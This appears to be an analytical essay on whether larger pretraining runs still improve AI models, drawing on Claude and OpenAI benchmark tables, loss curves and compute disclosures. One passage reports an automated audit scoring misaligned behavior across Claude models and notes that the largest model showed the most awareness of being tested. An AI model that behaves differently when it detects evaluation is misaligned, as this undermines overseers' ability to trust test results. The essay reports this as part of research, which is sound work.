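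High serving costs can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic was already selling Claude 3 Opus at $75 per million output tokens and charged the same for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, so it was evidently willing to sell a large model at that price. Cost would have ruled out 3.5 Opus only if the model was much more expensive to run than those two, or if it wasn't far enough ahead of the new Sonnet for customers to pay five times as much. Anthropic later lowered its Opus prices to $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, but outsiders can't tell from the price how large that model is.

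The smaller models did improve sharply, as they might have if Anthropic had used Opus internally to help train them. According to the Anthropic announcement quoted by Willison (2024), the new Sonnet scored 49% on SWE-bench Verified, and the new Haiku scored 40.6%, ahead of many systems built on the June Sonnet. But better post-training could have produced these gains without Opus, and Amodei's denial, if read broadly, rules out help from Opus, at least for Sonnet.

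Lee's argument is strong evidence that 3.5 Opus was not dramatically better than what Anthropic was already selling, but the model could still have scaled exactly as predicted. In the invented example from Amodei's DeepSeek essay, spending ten times as much adds 20 points to a coding score. Suppose Anthropic had spent ten times as much on 3.5 Opus as on the new Sonnet, but used methods six months older. Amodei guesses that methods improve fourfold each year, so half a year would bring a twofold improvement, or 6 points. Opus would then lead by 14 points instead of 20. Whether customers would pay five times as much for that lead is a separate business question.

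Most likely, therefore, 3.5 Opus improved on its predecessor but offered too little over the new Sonnet to justify its price. This explanation is consistent with both Bloomberg's source and SemiAnalysis. It counts against the idea that any larger model will pay for itself, but does little to weaken or strengthen the evidence for the scaling law.

None of these accounts included the model's loss, size, training compute or benchmark scores. Without them, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the model performed worse than the scaling curve predicted or matched the prediction but wasn't worth selling. It is also unclear how far Anthropic got with the later stages of training, or whether it used any of that work in Claude 4.

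### Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4

Anthropic released the next Opus, Claude Opus 4, on 22 May 2025, eleven months after promising 3.5 Opus. Anthropic's *Claude 4* introduced it as "the world's best coding model" and stressed its ability to work for several hours on one task. The Japanese company Rakuten had it reorganize open-source code on its own for seven hours. Anthropic presented Sonnet 4 as a major upgrade to Claude 3.7 Sonnet that didn't match Opus 4 in most areas but was more practical. Both models could answer immediately or reason at length first, which Anthropic calls extended thinking, and could use tools such as web search while reasoning. The company disclosed nothing about the size of the pretraining runs.

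The smaller model came very close to the larger one. These are the scores without extended thinking:

| Test | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.5% | 72.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, best of several attempts | 79.4% | 80.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 74.9% | 70.0% |
| MMMLU (academic knowledge in many languages) | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 73.7% | 72.6% |
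| AIME (competition mathematics) | 33.9% | 33.1% |
| Price per million tokens, input and output | $15 and $75 | $3 and $15 |

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, so Sonnet's lead in the first row is a single problem. For the second row, Anthropic had each model make several attempts, threw out those that broke existing tests, and used another model to pick the best of the rest. That raised both scores by about seven points, far more than the gap between Sonnet and Opus. Opus's largest lead was 4.9 points, in advanced science. This fits the idea that a bigger network holds more specialist knowledge, but the advantage is small and Opus costs five times as much.

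Standard tests may miss much of what larger models do better. Anthropic said that Opus 4 dramatically outperformed every Sonnet on long tasks, which short tests with fixed answers can't measure. A commenter on *Claude Sonnet 3.5.1 and Haiku 3.5* had earlier found Claude 3 Opus more creative than 3.5 Sonnet and better at many-sided philosophical questions, even though Sonnet scored higher on benchmarks.

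Anthropic's internal results were mixed too. *Claude 4*, a primer on the release, reports that Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 of 42 especially hard software problems in the company's safety evaluations. On one internal set of AI research tasks, it scored 0.355, below the 0.440 scored by the older, smaller Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### How commentators read the release

Assessments of Claude 4 mostly suggested that AI was still improving. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Opus 4 was probably the best model available for anyone who didn't care about price or speed. *Anthropic debuts new Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus models* noted that Claude 4 ranked first in WebDev Arena, where people vote on web pages that models have built. *Anthropic’s new Claude 4 AI models can reason over many steps* reported that Opus 4 beat OpenAI's o3 on SWE-bench Verified but not on every benchmark.

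Zvi, in *Claude 4 You*, was less enthusiastic about Sonnet 4. He thought its work as an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools) justified the new version number, but he saw no big leap over 3.7 for other purposes. He also noticed some "small model smell", meaning that Sonnet 4 handled common cases well at the expense of rarer ones, and added, "That's what Opus is for." This is close to Amodei's idea that larger networks pick up rarer patterns, though Zvi was reporting an impression, and he used Opus for more than 90% of his own work.

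Others thought Anthropic was specializing in code. The newsletter Interconnects, in *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* (2025), observed that the new models had the same strengths in personality and software engineering as the first 3.5 Sonnet. RL also works best on coding. In January, Amodei had written that companies were working quickly to raise spending on RL to "hundreds of millions and billions" of dollars. Claude 4 appeared four months later, so it was natural to credit RL with most of the improvement.

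In April 2025 the machine-learning author Andriy Burkov, quoted in Willison (2025), blamed two disappointing models, GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 4, on the absence of RL for reasoning. He wrote that without it, greater size "no longer provides benefits". The Claude 4 results don't test this claim, because both models had been trained with RL. Turning off extended thinking only stops them from reasoning at length before they answer, so even the scores in the table reflect whatever the models learned from RL.

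### Why Claude 4 could not settle the question

Anthropic changed several things at once, all of which could have raised the scores. The training data of both models ran to March 2025, the most recent cutoff of any popular model at the time, as Willison noted in *Updated Anthropic model comparison table*. Anthropic had therefore done some new training on recent text, but the cutoff alone isn't enough to tell how much compute it used or whether it started again from scratch. The models had also learned to use tools while reasoning and to take fewer shortcuts in coding tasks.

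Amodei tends to attribute progress to several causes together. In an interview that Singju Post transcribed, he credited the steady arrival of better models to more compute, more data and new types of training. That may well be how Anthropic improves Claude, but it doesn't show what added compute would have achieved alone.

To measure that, a developer would have to pretrain two models with the same methods but different amounts of compute, then give both the same RL. It would also have to publish their losses after pretraining and their scores after RL. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 look a little like such a pair, since they came out together and had the same data cutoff. But a smaller model can make up for its size by training on more text or learning from the larger model. If Anthropic did either with Sonnet 4, the two would score alike even though the compute used in pretraining had improved both.

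## What the published loss and compute figures show

Outsiders couldn't judge Claude 3.5 Opus or Claude 4 as tests of scaling, partly because Anthropic had published no losses for them. AI companies almost never published such figures. Then, on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), and Kaplan replied on 4 December with the losses of Anthropic's.

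Pachocki and Kaplan were arguing about safety. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan thought loss alone made a poor limit, and much of his evidence for that also bears on whether scaling up pretraining is still worthwhile.

### Anthropic's losses

As oaoage explains, each company measured how well its pretrained models predict its own code, so loss levels can't be compared between companies. Repetitive code is easier to predict than varied code, and loss per token also depends on how a company splits text into tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237, but that doesn't mean Claude is three times better at prediction.

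机器之心 gives these figures from Kaplan's charts:

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
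| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

AECI is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. According to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, it draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic, so its scores don't exactly match the public ones. For scale, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

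Loss has kept falling, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining has hit a wall. Whether it fell faster in 2026 depends on which models one counts. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, loss dropped by 0.063 in 37 months, or about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, it fell at nearly the same rate in released models, about 0.022 a year. It fell faster in three models that Anthropic has not released, from 0.238 in August to 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November. That is about 0.05 a year, two and a half times the earlier rate, but it covers only three months.

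机器之心 describes the curve as plunging in 2026, but its list has no entries between February 2025 and April 2026, the period of Claude 4. The drop from 0.279 to 0.250 could have happened at any point in those fourteen months.

### Higher scores at the same loss

Several models score higher on AECI than earlier ones with little or no change in loss. Across the Claude Sonnets from 3.5 to 3.7, the score rose ten points while the loss stayed at 0.279. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points above Fable 5 with a loss only 0.002 lower. At OpenAI, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 both have losses of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. Its successor, o3, scores 149 with a loss of 0.902.

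GPT-4.5 shows the opposite pattern. Its loss, 0.876, is well below o3's, but it scores only 137. As 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) points out, a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most.

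The same figures contain some of the better evidence that pretraining raises ability. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are both non-reasoning models, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, scores ten points higher. The reasoning models o1 and o3 score 15.5 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o, with almost no change in loss. OpenAI gained more from RL than from pretraining in those years, but ten points is half the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

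Anthropic may also have reused one pretrained model for all three Sonnets and improved only the later training. If so, the loss stayed at 0.279 because Anthropic hadn't tried a better pretraining run, and that figure doesn't show whether one would have helped.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much of open models' improvement came without lower loss. He took 19 reasoning models with public parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each one's score on Epoch AI's index from its loss and release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group rose by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their improvement came without lower loss. Roughly the rest could be credited to better pretraining, whether through compute or method. Ivanov doesn't know whether the split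 holds for closed models like Claude, and 19 models is a small sample.

### Time on the axis instead of compute

Kaplan and Pachocki both plot loss against date rather than compute, so their plots don't show how much extra compute lowers the loss. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes OpenAI's curve as support for the title's claim, but would still "love to see the same plot with training FLOPs on the x-axis".

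An example shows how much this matters. Take the fall from 0.279 for the Sonnets to 0.250 for Mythos Preview. Under the 2020 scaling law, with its exponent of 0.05, the compute needed for that fall grows by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.279}{0.250}\right)^{1/0.05} = 1.116^{20} \approx 9$$

This is a ninefold increase in effective compute, meaning the compute that Anthropic would have needed if its methods had not changed. Anthropic may have used nine times as many operations, made its methods nine times as efficient, or combined smaller increases in both.

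The loss figures are equally consistent with fast and slow improvement in methods, so the share of the ninefold increase credited to extra compute depends on which rate is assumed. Amodei's guess of a fourfold gain each year compounds to a factor of about 13 over the 22 months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Mythos Preview. That would account for the whole increase without any extra compute, though his guess also counts better hardware. The older estimate of a 1.68-fold gain each year compounds to only 2.6, so compute would have to account for the remaining factor of 3.5.

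The ninefold figure is also uncertain. Kaplan and colleagues measured their exponent in 2020 on internet text, not on Anthropic's code, and their formula sets no lower limit on loss. If the true exponent for this code were 0.1, the same fall in loss would take about three times the compute rather than nine.

Even with compute on the axis, it might be impossible to divide the credit cleanly between scale and better methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that some methods help more in larger runs. In an invented example, mixture of experts (a design in which only part of the network works on each token) gives a gain of a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. A developer with little compute would miss most of that gain, because it requires both the method and the scale.

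### What Anthropic disclosed about compute

The main public evidence on compute is McCandlish's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations each. He added that many took considerably less, and that the statement covers some of the models that advanced the frontier. He later clarified that the figure includes the RL stage, according to the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

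In 机器之心's account of his post, Kaplan says better methods account for most of the growth in ability, so total training compute is now a weaker indicator of a model's capability than pretraining loss. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ operations, even if it put no limit on the speed of its own research. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

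This argument for buying chips differs from the one people usually base on scaling laws. A company can benefit from ten times as much compute without making any single run ten times as large. It might run ten times as many experiments and find better methods, which lower the loss for the same amount of training compute.

Anthropic has a policy interest in McCandlish's disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations, and Anthropic has argued since June for lowering it to 10²⁵. The disclosure helps that case, and outsiders can't check it. But a company that raises money to buy compute has little reason to understate how much its models need.

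The weak point is the word "most". McCandlish gave no figure for any single model, and the exceptions could include the largest ones.

### Mythos and the return on size

The Mythos models are probably Anthropic's largest, but the company hasn't published their size. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards against misuse in Fable. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that the 5.1 versions cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. This is twice the price of Claude Opus 4.5. The 5.2 versions cost $8 and $40 and write up to 30% faster. Price is a poor guide to size across generations, though, since Claude 3 Opus cost more than any of these.

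Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks McCandlish's wording is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more than 10²⁶ operations. He guesses that Fable 5 may have taken about 3 × 10²⁶, and that with methods found since then, an equally good model would take about a third of that, or 10²⁶. He also suspects that Fable 5.2 is the same pretrained model trained for longer. If these outsider's guesses are right, an unusually large training run contributed a good deal to Anthropic's best models, even though most of the year's models used less than 10²⁶ operations.

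If size had helped that much, one might expect a jump in ability when Mythos arrived. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of AECI and saw a substantial jump with Mythos, followed by a slope about 1.6 times as steep as before. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation, that large-scale RL perhaps reached Anthropic a year after OpenAI. Anthropic's progress on Epoch AI's public index roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, much as OpenAI's had in 2024 when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's speedup began before the release of Mythos Preview, which somewhat favors the RL explanation, but the data are sparse, and size and RL could both have contributed.

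The losses suggest that method matters at least as much as size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a lower loss than the larger Claude 3 Opus. In September 2026, Opus 5.5, from a line of smaller models than Fable, reached a loss of 0.243, lower than both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The smaller models may have trained on far more text, so they didn't necessarily use less compute. But each beat an earlier model from a line of larger models on loss, not just on benchmark scores that RL could have raised.

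Kaplan also compares models of different sizes that went through later training as a single batch. An automated audit scored their misaligned behavior (lower is better). Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. Kaplan attributes the pattern to stronger pretrained models generalizing better from training in good behavior. This would be a benefit of pretraining that no capabilities index measures. He calls the evidence preliminary because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested.

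The top two models in that batch, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, are close in ability. Fable 5.2, the larger model, scores two points higher on AECI and has a loss 0.006 lower. Anthropic gained 9.5 points in the five months from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, so at that pace a two-point lead equals about a month of progress.

### OpenAI's flat years and sudden drop

OpenAI's losses fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and then barely moved. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after pretraining. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, reaching 0.761 with GPT-6.2 Astra and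 0.732 with an unreleased model in November.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham at METR fitted two straight lines to the loss curve in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

The reports of late 2024 were therefore right that something had gone wrong with pretraining at OpenAI, and GPT-4.5 appears to be part of it. If it used ten times GPT-4's compute, as Karpathy estimated, the loss should have fallen from 0.91 to about 0.81 under the 2020 exponent, but it fell only to 0.876. Some of the shortfall may come from measurement, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that it didn't correct for this. Or the exponent may be much smaller for OpenAI's code. With the slope calculated from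 these two models, the ninefold estimate for Anthropic would become a factor of several hundred, so that estimate is very uncertain.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, has a mundane explanation for the later drop. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and could then use computing power that it had been unable to exploit. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, only that other explanations have to beat it. It fits Kaplan's experience that when scaling seems to break, the fault usually lies in the training. On this account the flat years were no sign of a limit, though the drop that followed mixes compute and method just as Anthropic's curve does.

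The shape of the curve might also be an artifact of measurement, a worry Mowshowitz attributes to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. Ord has also objected that recent models train more heavily on code, which would lower their loss on code without making them better in general. Ivanov found that this matters little for open models, whose losses on web text, code and other material gave much the same result. That weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, since Ivanov couldn't run the test on OpenAI's models. Anthropic's falling loss is only partial confirmation, because Anthropic also measured it on code.

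According to 机器之心, METR's analysis found that loss improved four to ten times faster than before, while Epoch AI's index of ability showed no comparable speed-up. The earlier speed-up in ability that came with reasoning models doesn't match the loss figures either, since it began in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was flat.

Perhaps RL was adding less by 2026 and pretraining made up the difference, keeping the index on a steady trend. Or loss on one company's code may have become a worse guide to general ability. Nobody has yet published data that would show which explanation is right.

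OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and Pachocki forecasts further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, replied that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. If OpenAI's loss keeps falling at the rate it has since February, it would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months, so Pachocki's forecast should be testable soon.

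### The postponed pretraining run

On 30 November 2026, four days before Kaplan's post, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes his main reasons in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. He wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (its parameters, which a thief could copy). He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei would postpone the run further if necessary. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it to improve later ones.

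The delay makes most sense if Amodei expects the run to produce a considerably more capable model. A company in what he calls a race would be unlikely to give up six weeks to protect a model only slightly better than the last. The delay is more informative than his remark in February that pretraining was still bringing gains, because delaying means losing time in that race.

It is less clear how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished a pretraining run and would have spent those weeks on later training anyway. The essay also came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, and a hint that the next model will be powerful enough to need extra protection is unlikely to deter investors.

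Amodei gave no figure for the run's compute. Nesov guesses about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. Most of the year's Claude models used less than a fifteenth of that. If that guess is anywhere near right, Anthropic is still betting on much larger pretraining runs, even though Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without them.
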